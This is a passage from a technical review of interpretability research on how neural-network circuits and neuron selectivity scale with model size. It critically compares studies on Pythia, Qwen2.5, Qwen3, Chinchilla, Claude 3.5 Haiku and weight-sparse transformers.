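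The model also limits only the total variance of all the neurons together, so a few neurons can have very large signals while the rest have small ones, and isolation has no upper limit. If each neuron had its own variance limit, isolation would stop rising once an important feature's neuron reached that limit.

### How averages can fall while important features get cleaner

In the example, the tenth feature accounts for 97% of the variance in its clearest neuron in the smaller network and 99.6% in the larger one. But the average share of variance from an isolated feature across all neurons, counting neurons without one as zero, falls from about 3% to 1.5%. A researcher who studies the tenth feature would conclude that neurons become more selective with size, while one who samples neurons at random would conclude the opposite.

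A random sample of 1,000 neurons from the larger network would include only about 12 of its 200 matched neurons. Neurons for important features could therefore become cleaner with size even though Wang, Di and colleagues measured falling scores in random neurons and Zimmermann and colleagues found no improvement in the random units they tested. The networks that Zimmermann and colleagues compared also differed in design and training.

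The model also fits the mixed results from sparse probes. The feature of rank 100 has no isolated neuron in the smaller network but accounts for 88% of the variance in one neuron in the larger network. In a probe, this would look like a programming language or a fact gaining a dedicated neuron. The feature of rank 10 changes much less because it was already nearly clean in the smaller network. Features ranked below 400 have no isolated neuron in either network, and most compound words could be features of this kind.

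For a task that small models already do well, the benefit is therefore probably small. Interference falls from 3.2% to 0.4% of the variance in the tenth feature's neuron, which may make little difference to someone tracing a circuit.

### Features without a neuron of their own

A feature that no single neuron isolates may still be well represented. Suppose it contributes 1% of the variance in each of 100 neurons. No one neuron would detect it well, but a weighted sum of all 100 could, because their other signals would partly cancel out. The three neurons for "social security" work this way on a smaller scale. A circuit could read such a feature cleanly even if every neuron involved looked polysemantic.

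Matching can also undercount selective neurons when several respond to the same feature. The mathematical model assigns one neuron to each well-isolated feature, and the matching method normally allows each neuron only one partner. If a larger model has several neurons selective for French, some may therefore count as unmatched. When Dravid and colleagues allowed more than one partner, they found more matches but similar exponents. Even this change would miss the cloned neurons in image classifiers, which match only as groups.

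Selective neurons do not guarantee a small circuit, since a larger model may use more of them for the same task. Dravid and colleagues also matched only MLP neurons, so their comparison excludes attention heads, which make up the whole IOI circuit in GPT-2 small.

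## How circuits for the same task change with model size

A circuit can grow even while its features become cleaner, so the overall effect of model size has to come from measurements of whole circuits. Tigges and colleagues made the first systematic comparison, using Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They chose four tasks that small models can do:

- IOI, choosing between two names.
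- Greater-than, completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.
- Subject-verb agreement, choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet".
- Gendered pronouns, choosing "he" over "she" after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't".

All the models except the 70-million-parameter one performed about equally well on each task by the end of training, so these are close to fixed tasks.

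### More nodes in larger Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits at 154 points in each model's training, so ablating every edge in turn would have taken too long. Instead, they used gradients to estimate how much the output would change if an edge carried its activation from the corrupted prompt. They ranked the edges by this estimate, then searched for the smallest set of top-ranked edges that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

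Larger models tended to have more nodes (heads and MLPs) in their circuits for all four tasks. The correlation between the number of parameters and the average number of nodes was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. Tigges and colleagues conclude that larger models don't necessarily have more specialised heads, but that "more heads will take on the same roles". This duplication would make the circuits larger.

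These correlations rest on only the six Pythia sizes in this range, and with six data points a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only the correlation for greater-than does. The IOI correlation also includes the 70-million-parameter model, which had the smallest circuit but never learned the task. The averages include checkpoints from before the models could do the tasks, but these are only about a tenth of the total.

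The search method could also have exaggerated the growth, because it capped circuits at 5% of a model's edges. Makou and colleagues count 1,324 edges in the 70-million-parameter model and 80,581 in the 1.4-billion-parameter one. In graphs of that size, the cap would be 66 edges in the smaller model and 4,029 in the larger. If a task needed more than 66 edges in the smaller model, the search would have missed the rest.

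### The same steps in every model

The IOI algorithm changed little with model size. The Pythia models follow the same main steps as GPT-2 small, except that copy suppression heads also help produce the answer. These heads lower the scores of words that have already appeared, and in Pythia they lower the repeated name's score more than the other name's.

Tigges and colleagues compared models by measuring how much of each step the known types of head could explain. They ablated those heads, measured the effect on the next step, and divided it by the effect of ablating every head that could influence that step. The ratio was generally above 50% in all the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. The main difference between the models was that the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate token heads in its circuit, while the larger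 models did.

The number of nodes grew while the list of roles hardly changed, which is consistent with several heads sharing each role. But the percentages don't show how many heads share a role, and they don't rule out heads of no known type, so some of the added nodes could be doing something new.

Circuits in larger models also kept more of the same nodes from one checkpoint to the next. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped being one after about 30 billion, with no visible effect on performance. Part of the larger models' greater stability may come from their circuits having more nodes. Replacing one node in a ten-node circuit gives a Jaccard index of 9/11, or 0.82, between the old and new circuits, while replacing one node in a 50-node circuit gives 49/51, or 0.96.

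### A smaller share of the edges

Makou and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite trend. Their task was to copy a word from earlier in a list. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the target. They ran Conmy and colleagues' edge-by-edge search with common words, rare words and mixtures, which gave 15 circuits for each model.

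| Parameters | Width | Edges in the graph | Edges kept | Share kept | Heads used | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 512 | 1,324 | 409 | 30.9% | 41 of 48 | 0.25 |
| 160 million | 768 | 11,467 | 1,407 | 12.3% | 98 of 144 | 0.29 |
| 410 million | 1,024 | 80,581 | 3,581 | 4.4% | 215 of 384 | 0.32 |
| 1 billion | 2,048 | 10,009 | 915 | 9.1% | 79 of 128 | 0.52 |
| 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 80,581 | 2,277 | 2.8% | 170 of 384 | 0.56 |

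The circuit's share of the model's edges fell from 30.9% in the smallest model to 2.8% in the largest, but the number of edges in the circuit rose from 409 to 2,277. The 1-billion-parameter model does not fit the trend because it has only 16 layers with eight heads each, which gives it a smaller graph than the 410-million-parameter model.

The circuits were not equally faithful. KL divergence, in the last column, measures how far a circuit's predictions are from the full model's, with 0 meaning identical. It ranged from 0.23 to 0.27 in the smallest model, depending on the words, and from 0.51 to 0.65 in the largest. A circuit that reproduced the largest model as closely as the others reproduced theirs would probably need more edges, so the percentages probably overstate the difference. This can't explain the whole fall, though, because a circuit with 30.9% of the largest model's edges would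 have about 24,900 of them, 11 times as many as the search kept.

### Comparing models at the same threshold

The absolute numbers are harder to trust because the threshold for removing an edge varied between models. The threshold for the 1-billion-parameter model was more than six times the one for the 410-million-parameter model. Makou and colleagues tried 11 thresholds on each model. They rejected those that gave a poor match to the full model or a circuit outside the size range they expected for that model, and one of the researchers then chose from the rest. This was reasonable for comparing circuits within a model, which was their purpose, but it means that their expectations about size partly determined the sizes in the table.

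They also report how many edges each model kept at the next threshold up and the next one down. Lining these figures up gives a comparison at equal thresholds, with one circuit behind each number:

| Parameters | Width | Edges in the graph | Edges kept at 0.00158 | At 0.00063 | At 0.00025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 512 | 1,324 | 436 | 590 | – |
| 160 million | 768 | 11,467 | 904 | 1,396 | 2,138 |
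| 410 million | 1,024 | 80,581 | – | 2,073 | 3,444 |
| 1 billion | 2,048 | 10,009 | 939 | 1,425 | – |
| 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 80,581 | 1,197 | 2,097 | 3,770 |

The models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters have the same number of layers and heads, but the larger model is twice as wide. In two comparisons at equal thresholds, the wider model kept 1% and 9% more edges. The original, unequal thresholds had made its circuit look 36% smaller. The models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters, which have graphs of similar size but very different widths, also kept nearly the same number of edges as each other.

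Adding layers and heads had a larger effect. The two largest models have the same width, but the 1.4-billion-parameter model has three times as many heads and a graph eight times the size. Its circuit had 27% more edges at one threshold and 47% more at another. So a circuit's edge count seems to grow with the number of components rather than with width, but much more slowly than the graph.

This is the closest available comparison of width and component count in pretrained language models, but it has weaknesses. Equal thresholds don't guarantee equal faithfulness. To save memory, the search also used fewer prompts in larger models, 128 for the 410-million-parameter model and 64 for the 1.4-billion-parameter one. Each head in the larger of these two models also has 128 dimensions instead of 64, a difference inside the nodes that edge counts don't reflect.

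### A core and many interchangeable edges

Circuits found in repeated searches on the same kind of words overlapped less in larger models. Pairs of circuits from the smallest model had an average Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.39 for the largest. Random circuits of these sizes would have indices of about 0.18 and 0.01, so chance overlap explains only part of the drop.

The circuits nevertheless seemed to carry out the same computation. Makou and colleagues separated the edges that appeared for every type of word, the shared core, from those that appeared for only one. Previous token heads and induction heads, which make up the usual copying mechanism, were nearly always in the core. The edges found for only one type could not do the task by themselves. Adding them to the core improved accuracy, but in the largest model the improvement on other types of word was 97% as large as on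 the type they were found for.

The edges shared by every condition recovered less of the full circuit's accuracy as the models grew, from 71% in the smallest to 14% in the largest. Adding the edges that appeared in most conditions raised the recovered accuracy to at least 99% in every model except the smallest. Larger models therefore seem to have more interchangeable edges, and the search chooses among them almost arbitrarily.

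This is evidence of redundancy, but not necessarily of a more complicated mechanism. The same few types of head could still explain the copying, while dozens of weaker connections supply the rest of the accuracy. Using fewer prompts in the larger models would also make the search noisier and reduce agreement between runs.

### How the rules for a circuit affect its size

At the thresholds that Makou and colleagues tested, the choice of threshold affected circuit size more than a doubling of width did. The search method mattered too. They also tried the gradient-based method that Tigges and colleagues had used, and found that it needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to reach even half of the full model's accuracy. In the larger models, that was 14 to 27% of all edges, far above the 5% limit in the earlier study. (The tasks were different, so this doesn't mean that the earlier circuits were incomplete.)

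The way researchers test a circuit can hide such differences. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if any one of them is in the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A circuit that passes such a test may therefore look much smaller than the set of connections that produced the score.

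Some studies avoid choosing a threshold by giving every circuit the same share of the model's edges. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) shows a drawback of this in Qwen3-8B. With 2.5% of the edges, circuits found for some spelling tasks could also do arithmetic reasonably well. The smallest circuits for these tasks with faithfulness above 0.85 did worse at arithmetic, probably because the fixed-size circuits had included edges that spelling didn't need. A fixed share also determines in advance how circuit size compares between models. In the Pythia models, 2.5% would be 33 edges in the smallest model and about 2,000 in the largest.

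Circuit sizes are also hard to compare when faithfulness varies. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports circuits for WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous word refers to. The number of nodes rose from 312 in GPT-2 Large to 423 in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia and 487 in Llama-7B, but faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that the circuit preserved, fell from 0.86 to 0.83 and 0.81. The larger circuits would have needed still more nodes to be equally faithful. This is weak evidence about capacity because the three models come from different families and the task is hard enough that larger models usually do it better.

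### Multiple-choice answers in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum and colleagues analysed Chinchilla, a much larger model with 80 layers of 64 attention heads, or 5,120 heads in total. Using multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, they studied how the model produces the letter of the correct answer, but not how it determines which answer is correct.

Lieberum and colleagues first measured each component's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the logit of the right letter relative to the average for A, B, C and D. A few components had moderately large effects, and many had small ones. 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers inserted these components' activations from one question while the model was answering another, the model mostly gave the first question's letter.

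The 32 heads are only 0.6% of Chinchilla's heads, but they are the output end of the circuit, not all of it. They fell into four rough groups:

- Correct letter heads attend to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output.
- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four labels.
- Single letter heads mostly attend to one particular label, whether or not it is right.
- Amplification heads seem to strengthen information that earlier components have already put in the residual stream.

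Further back in the circuit, Lieberum and colleagues found content gatherer heads, which bring information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. The correct letter heads use this information to choose a label. Most of the 13 MLPs were oddly specialised, strongly supporting one or two letters when those were right and giving little or no support to the others when they were right.

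The attention of the correct letter heads was quite simple. A head sets its attention by comparing a query vector, computed at the current token, with a key vector computed at each token it could attend to. Lieberum and colleagues reduced the queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting the heads' performance. In that space, the keys for A, B, C and D sat at the corners of a tetrahedron, which keeps the four options equally far apart.

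The meaning of these three dimensions was less clear. Some tests were consistent with the idea that they represent an answer's place in the list, since changing the punctuation between answers or removing the introduction to the question made no real difference. But with random letters as labels, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the improvement in loss, so they seem to use the particular letters as well. The researchers also could not explain why the two components with the largest direct effects mattered much less once effects on later components were included.

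Even this very large model therefore had a fairly small set of components that wrote the answer, and existing methods could find it. The study can't show whether the circuit is cleaner than in a small model, because the smaller Chinchilla models can't do the task. The 7-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 68% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Lieberum and colleagues think the smaller models fail because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because finding the letter is inherently hard.

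### How many heads it takes to break a task

Venkatesh measured concentration in three Pythia models and three Qwen2.5 models by counting how many heads had to be ablated to destroy 80% of performance. The tasks were IOI, continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens (induction), and completing facts such as "The capital of France is". The table gives results for facts that all three models in a family knew (84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5).

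| Model | IOI | Induction | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 5 | over 20 (no working circuit) | 135 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh attributes the difference between the families to the design of their attention layers. Besides queries and keys, every head uses values, which are the information it copies from the tokens it attends to. Pythia uses standard multi-head attention, in which each head computes its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values. The largest of the Qwen2.5 models has 28 query heads and four key-value heads per layer, so seven query heads share each key-value head. Developers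 adopted this design to save memory, because a model has to store keys and values for all the text it has processed.

According to Venkatesh, the shared values act as a bottleneck that concentrates the computation for a task in a few places. If so, attention design would matter more than model size for how easily researchers can find a circuit. Since most leading models now use some kind of sharing, they might be easier to study than their size suggests.

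### Whether grouped-query attention explains the difference

The numbers for the two families count different things. Disabling a key-value head in Qwen2.5 disables all six or seven query heads that depend on it. This effect shows in Venkatesh's list of the five most important IOI heads for each Qwen2.5 model, where all five always belong to one group and so share the same values.

Each removal in Qwen2.5 takes out a key-value head shared by six or seven query heads, which is more heads than need to be removed in Pythia for IOI. For induction, six removals could disable up to 36 query heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 42 in the 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 22 and 28 heads in the Pythia models of similar size. The result is similar when removals are counted as a share of the parts that can be removed separately. Six is 11% of the 56 key-value heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter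 Qwen2.5, while 22 is 6% of the 384 heads in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. Factual recall is the only task for which Qwen2.5 remains far more concentrated than Pythia by either count.

The results for facts have another possible explanation. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for facts is in layer 0, the first layer. All later layers build on this layer's output, so a head there might be necessary for almost any task. In each of these models, the most important heads for IOI and for facts also share a key-value head, although the two tasks have little in common.

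Venkatesh ran a control for IOI and found that disabling a random middle-layer head did no damage. The damage therefore depends on which head is disabled, but the heads that matter may not be specific to IOI. A better test would measure how disabling the layer-0 head affects performance on ordinary text or an unrelated task. The induction results don't show whether a head is task-specific, because Venkatesh scored heads for that task by whether they attended to the right earlier token. A head that prepared the input for the rest of the model would not score highly on this measure.

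The size of the damage also suggests that the layer-0 head does something more basic than IOI. Disabling it in the 1.5-billion-parameter model changed the average logit difference from 1.37 to −1.03, so the wrong name now had the higher logit on average. The rest of the model may favour the repeated name without this head, or later layers may have received inputs unlike any in training. Neither explanation would make the head a complete circuit for the task.

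Venkatesh found that the same heads mattered for easy and difficult facts in Qwen2.5, while in Pythia the important heads changed with difficulty, and argues that this stability would make grouped-query models easier to monitor. But if the layer-0 head is necessary for everything, it will rank first for both sets of facts.

Venkatesh's reported results are also inconsistent. Venkatesh writes at one point that breaking factual recall in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 took eight removals, but reports one in the results table and in another sentence in the same section. This matters because Venkatesh describes a sudden change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, from a circuit that takes eight removals to break to one that takes a single removal. If the table is right, the number didn't change, although the most important head did move from layer 4 to layer 0. The paper also gives the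 same damage figures, 97.2% and 92.8% in the two larger models, for disabling one key-value head and for disabling all of layer 0.

Even without these problems, the comparison could not isolate the effect of attention design, as Venkatesh acknowledges. Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizers and training methods. Their prompts also differed, with Pythia completing sentences and Qwen2.5 answering questions. Circuits can vary between families for many reasons. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that models of different designs, all with about 1 billion parameters, used different circuits for the same tasks. A proper test would train two otherwise identical models, one with grouped-query attention and one without.

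### Large circuits with a few important heads

Comparisons within one model family are more informative about size. From the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia to the 6.9-billion one, the number of heads Venkatesh had to disable rose from two to three for IOI, from 22 to 28 for induction and from 50 to 93 for shared facts. These counts grew by factors of 1.3 to 1.9, while the total number of heads grew by a factor of about 2.7, from 384 to 1,024. Performance in the larger model therefore depended on more heads, but on a smaller share of its heads.

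The smallest Pythia does not fit this pattern. It needed five heads removed for IOI and 135 of its 144 heads removed for facts, more than either of the other models. But it scored the right name only slightly above the wrong one in IOI and got only 91 of the 493 facts right, so these figures are weak evidence of how a competent small model would organise the tasks.

The choice of facts affected the count more than model size did. Venkatesh had to remove 93 heads to destroy 80% of the 6.9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 84 facts that every Pythia model knew, but only four when testing it on all 357 facts it knew. The shared facts are easier, and the model answered them correctly by a wider margin, so it could lose many heads before getting them wrong. A count based on accuracy therefore depends on the model's confidence as well as its redundancy. But confidence doesn't explain the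 increase from 50 to 93, because the 1.4-billion-parameter model was slightly more confident about the shared facts than the larger one.

A large circuit can also depend mostly on a few components. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, the copying circuits that Makou and colleagues found used about 170 heads. On a similar copying task, Venkatesh eliminated 80% of the same model's performance by disabling 22 heads. The prompts and measures differed, but the figures suggest that roughly one in eight of the circuit's heads account for most of its performance. In Chinchilla, too, a few output components had large effects and many had small ones.

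As the Pythia models gain layers and heads, more components make small contributions to a task, so a circuit needs more nodes and edges to reproduce most of the model's performance. These added components are a small part of the larger model, which helps explain why the circuit's share of the model falls even as the circuit grows. The number of heads that account for most of the performance depends more on the task than on model size. Two or three are enough for IOI, but facts require dozens.

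## Whether different tasks share more components in larger models

The studies that measure overlap between tasks show no steady trend with model size. In theory, overlap could fall because a larger model has more components, so unrelated tasks could each have their own. It could also rise if the larger model learns general mechanisms that several tasks use. Training updates for different tasks interfere less in wider models, but the finished circuits could still overlap.

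### Three ways to measure overlap

The Jaccard index (components in both circuits divided by components in either) is low when the circuits differ greatly in size. If a 20-component circuit lies entirely inside a 60-component one, the index is only 20/60, or 0.33. The index also weights every component equally, however much it contributes.

A more direct test is whether one task's circuit can perform another task. Researchers run the model on task A with only the edges in task B's circuit intact, then calculate faithfulness as usual. If the full model has a logit difference of 4 on the original prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, and B's circuit gives 2, this cross-task faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75.

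Researchers can also ablate task B's circuit and measure how much performance on task A drops, which can give a very different answer. Suppose two tasks use ten components each and share two that are essential to both. Their Jaccard index is 2/18, or 0.11. Ablating either circuit ruins performance on both tasks, but neither circuit can perform the other task because it lacks eight of that task's components.

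### Heads and MLPs in the circuits for every task

Li and Subramani compared circuits for two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions. They first tested seven models, but a revised version of the study focuses on five with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters.

For each example, the researchers used gradients to estimate the importance of every attention head and MLP, and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its examples. The components kept were very consistent across examples of the same task. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, a task's circuit included 91 to 100% of the components kept for an average example.

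Circuits for different tasks also overlapped. The table gives the average number of components two circuits share divided by the average number in either. The last column is roughly what the overlap would be if each circuit kept its numbers of heads and MLPs but they were picked at random.

| Model | Parameters | Heads and MLPs in the model | Overlap between tasks | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
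| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 234 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 billion | 700 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.0 billion | 1,188 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

Gemma's circuits overlap heavily mostly because the model has few MLPs. It has only 26, and a typical circuit includes about 22 of them, so any two circuits have to share most of their components. In Llama and Qwen3, the overlap was about twice what chance would give.

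The table can't show the effect of size, because each model comes from a different family. But the study's first version included two sizes of Qwen3, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In both, ablating another task's circuit damaged a task about as much as ablating its own circuit.

The amount of overlap also depends on how researchers estimate a component's importance. With a second gradient-based method, circuits for different tasks shared only 11 to 31% of their components. In the Llama models, the two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of only 0.15 to 0.45, which is about as low as the overlap between different tasks under the first method.

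### Whether the shared components are necessary

A component could appear in every circuit without being necessary for every task. To test this, Li and Subramani divided each pair of circuits into the components they shared and those found in only one. Ablating the shared components reduced accuracy the most on every task except addition, so most tasks seem to need them.

The components that belonged to only one circuit were not very specific to its task, since ablating them usually hurt other tasks at least as much. Addition was again the exception. The components found only in its circuit accounted for 95% of its accuracy but only 25% of the accuracy on other tasks.

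Some of the shared components probably do work that any prompt requires. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, of which 14 were MLPs and three were attention heads. One head sent 76% of its attention to the token that marks the start of the text, which carries no information about the task. Another focused on the tokens relevant to each task, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in IOI. That head might be doing the same useful step in several tasks, but the researchers did not test this by changing its output.

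Most of the overlap disappeared when Li and Subramani built circuits from individual MLP neurons. They ablated each task's own circuit and other tasks' circuits, then compared how much accuracy the task lost. Ablating its own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more when circuits were built from heads and MLPs, but 29.4 points more when they were built from neurons. Two tasks can therefore depend on the same MLP while using mostly different neurons inside it.

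The neuron circuits varied from one example to the next, which was a different weakness. In Gemma 2 2B, a task's circuit covered only 9% of the neurons that mattered for an average example. Coverage was similarly low, at 17%, for features from sparse autoencoders.

A shared unit isn't always necessary for the task. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the most important features for each example cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. The recurring features seem to represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between examples.

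The difference in damage for neuron circuits was 26 points in Gemma 2 2B, 20 in Llama 3.2 3B and 44 in Qwen3 4B. The largest model's neurons were the most task-specific, but the middle-sized model's were the least, and the models again come from different families. Li and Subramani suggest that models above 4 billion parameters might have enough capacity for circuits that are both consistent within a task and distinct from other tasks. That would be a clear sign of cleaner circuits, but they did not test the idea.

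### Arithmetic and language in three sizes of Qwen3

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* offers a better comparison of sizes because three of its five models are Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The others are Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The study compared circuits for ten tasks, using the most important 2.5% of each model's edges.

Circuits for similar tasks were nearly interchangeable. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, a circuit for calculations written in digits had a faithfulness of 0.53 on calculations written in words, compared with 0.57 for that task's own circuit. The digit circuit scored between −0.01 and 0.07 on subject-verb agreement, gendered pronouns and naming categories (such as "flower" for roses).

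Although the arithmetic circuit was almost useless for language, the circuits for those three language tasks contained some edges that help with arithmetic. They scored 0.23 to 0.29 on calculations in digits, compared with 0.60 for the arithmetic circuit itself.

Several of the tasks are unsuitable for comparing model sizes. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement, for example, rose from 43% in the smallest Qwen3 to 100% in the largest. But all three models got at least 82% right on five tasks: calculating in digits, spelling out an expression in words, converting it back, finding the part of an expression to calculate first, and finding the main word of a phrase. Averaging the study's scores for these tasks gives:

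| Qwen3 model | Faithfulness of a task's own circuit | Faithfulness of another task's circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

There is no clear trend in how much different tasks share components as models grow. At every model size, a circuit from another task performed about half as well as the task's own circuit. Results for individual pairs of tasks changed in opposite directions. The calculation circuit became better at spelling out expressions as the models grew, with scores of 0.12, 0.24 and 0.40. The circuit for finding the main word of a phrase became worse at calculation, with scores of 0.47, 0.22 and 0.20.

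The fixed 2.5% share is a weakness here too, because in the largest Qwen3 it gave a faithfulness of 0.98 for spelling out expressions but only 0.60 for calculation. When the researchers instead sized that model's circuits to reach a faithfulness just above 0.85, arithmetic and language separated more clearly. They did not report the same analysis for the smaller Qwen3 models, so we can't tell from it whether overlap changes with model size when circuits are equally faithful.

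These results look very different from the heavy overlap that Li and Subramani found, but the two studies measured different things. Two circuits can include the same MLP but connect to it through different edges. In addition, ablation shows whether a task needs a component, while cross-task faithfulness shows whether a whole circuit is enough to perform the task.

### Features shared between languages

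The clearest report that sharing increases with model size is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They replaced its MLP neurons with a trained dictionary of up to 30 million features, most of which are inactive on any given token. They translated paragraphs between English, French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active in each version.

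Anthropic researchers calculated the Jaccard index of the active features for each pair of translations and compared it with the index for unrelated paragraphs. Features in the middle layers were the most likely to be active in both languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model did.

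This comparison does not isolate the effect of capacity, because it covers only two models and Haiku is probably also better at French and Chinese. The size of the feature dictionaries could matter too. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Haiku. However, larger dictionaries tend to split general features into more specific ones, which should reduce sharing between languages.

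The comparison also does not show that larger models have denser circuits, because Lindsey and colleagues counted features that were active in two languages, not the connections between features. If one feature for "opposite" replaces separate English, French and Chinese ones, sharing increases even though the total number of features falls.

A feature can also be active in several languages without having much influence in all of them. When Haiku had to give the opposite of "small" in each language, 20 of the 27 features the researchers had identified as multilingual were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in the simplified circuit for every prompt.

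### Telling useful sharing from unwanted overlap

Sharing components is useful when one general mechanism does the same job in several tasks, because researchers then have fewer mechanisms to understand and can apply an explanation from one task to another. Sharing is unwanted when unrelated tasks use the same component for different purposes, because changing it for one task may damage performance on the other. The Jaccard index can be the same in both cases.

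Merullo and colleagues found that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its attention heads with a circuit for naming the colours of objects. They took this as evidence that the tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that some of the shared heads might be needed for every task.

Swapping values can help distinguish these possibilities. The researcher replaces the value a component represents in one task with another, then makes the same replacement in a second task. If the component does the same job in both tasks, both answers should change as expected from that job. If the tasks use different features of the component, replacing one task's feature should leave the other task mostly unaffected, even though ablating the whole component would harm both. Ablating a component that supports all processing, as the layer-0 heads in Qwen2.5 may, would cause widespread damage,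 but the component would have no task-specific value to swap.

Lindsey and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a feature in Haiku that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They found it while tracing how the model calculates 36 + 59, but it was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, Haiku had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume came out in 1960. The correct year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, so the feature was doing the same arithmetic in the citation as in 36 + 59.

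They found similar evidence for sharing between languages. Replacing Haiku's features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt made the model produce synonyms in English, French and Chinese. However, the replacement features had to be about six times as strong as normal, so the substitution was not entirely natural.

None of these studies compared such swaps in small and large models from the same family, using tasks that all the models do well. Testing the effect of size would require that comparison. If a larger share of the swaps carried over between tasks in the larger models, those models would have more general mechanisms. If the tasks shared more components but fewer swaps carried over, the added overlap would be mostly unwanted.

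## Wider models with a limited number of connections

Added width clearly gives smaller circuits in one kind of model, the weight-sparse transformer, in which most of the weights are zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models at OpenAI for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* and found that, with the number of nonzero weights held fixed, wider models had smaller circuits for the same tasks. Ordinary models don't have this restriction because they are dense, meaning that nearly all their weights are nonzero.

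### Training with few connections

The models were similar in design to GPT-2 and learned to predict Python code. After every training update, Gao and colleagues kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. Each model started out dense, and the share of weights they kept usually fell over the first half of training. The sparsest models ended up with about one nonzero weight in 1,000.

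Unlike ordinary training, training with a limited number of connections favors circuits that use few of them. A neuron with only a few connections can't read a feature spread over hundreds of coordinates of the residual stream. A second copy of a mechanism also uses up connections that could lower the loss elsewhere.

### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. In a third, the correct choice depends on whether a variable was defined earlier as a set or a string.

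The circuits in this study are much more detailed than graphs of heads and MLPs. A node is one neuron, one channel (coordinate) inside an attention head, or one coordinate of the residual stream that a layer reads or writes. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. A change in width shows up in these graphs, unlike in the graphs for the Pythia models.

To find a circuit, the researchers gave every node a switch. Switching a node off froze its activation at its average over the training text. They then trained the switches to keep the task loss low while leaving as few nodes on as possible. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so they controlled each one with a number that training could adjust, and used the slope of a smooth curve as the gradient. For each model, they took the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer, so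 the circuits do the task about equally well.

### Smaller circuits in wider models

At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Disabling the nodes in a sparse model's circuit and leaving everything else intact badly damaged the model's performance, so those nodes were necessary.

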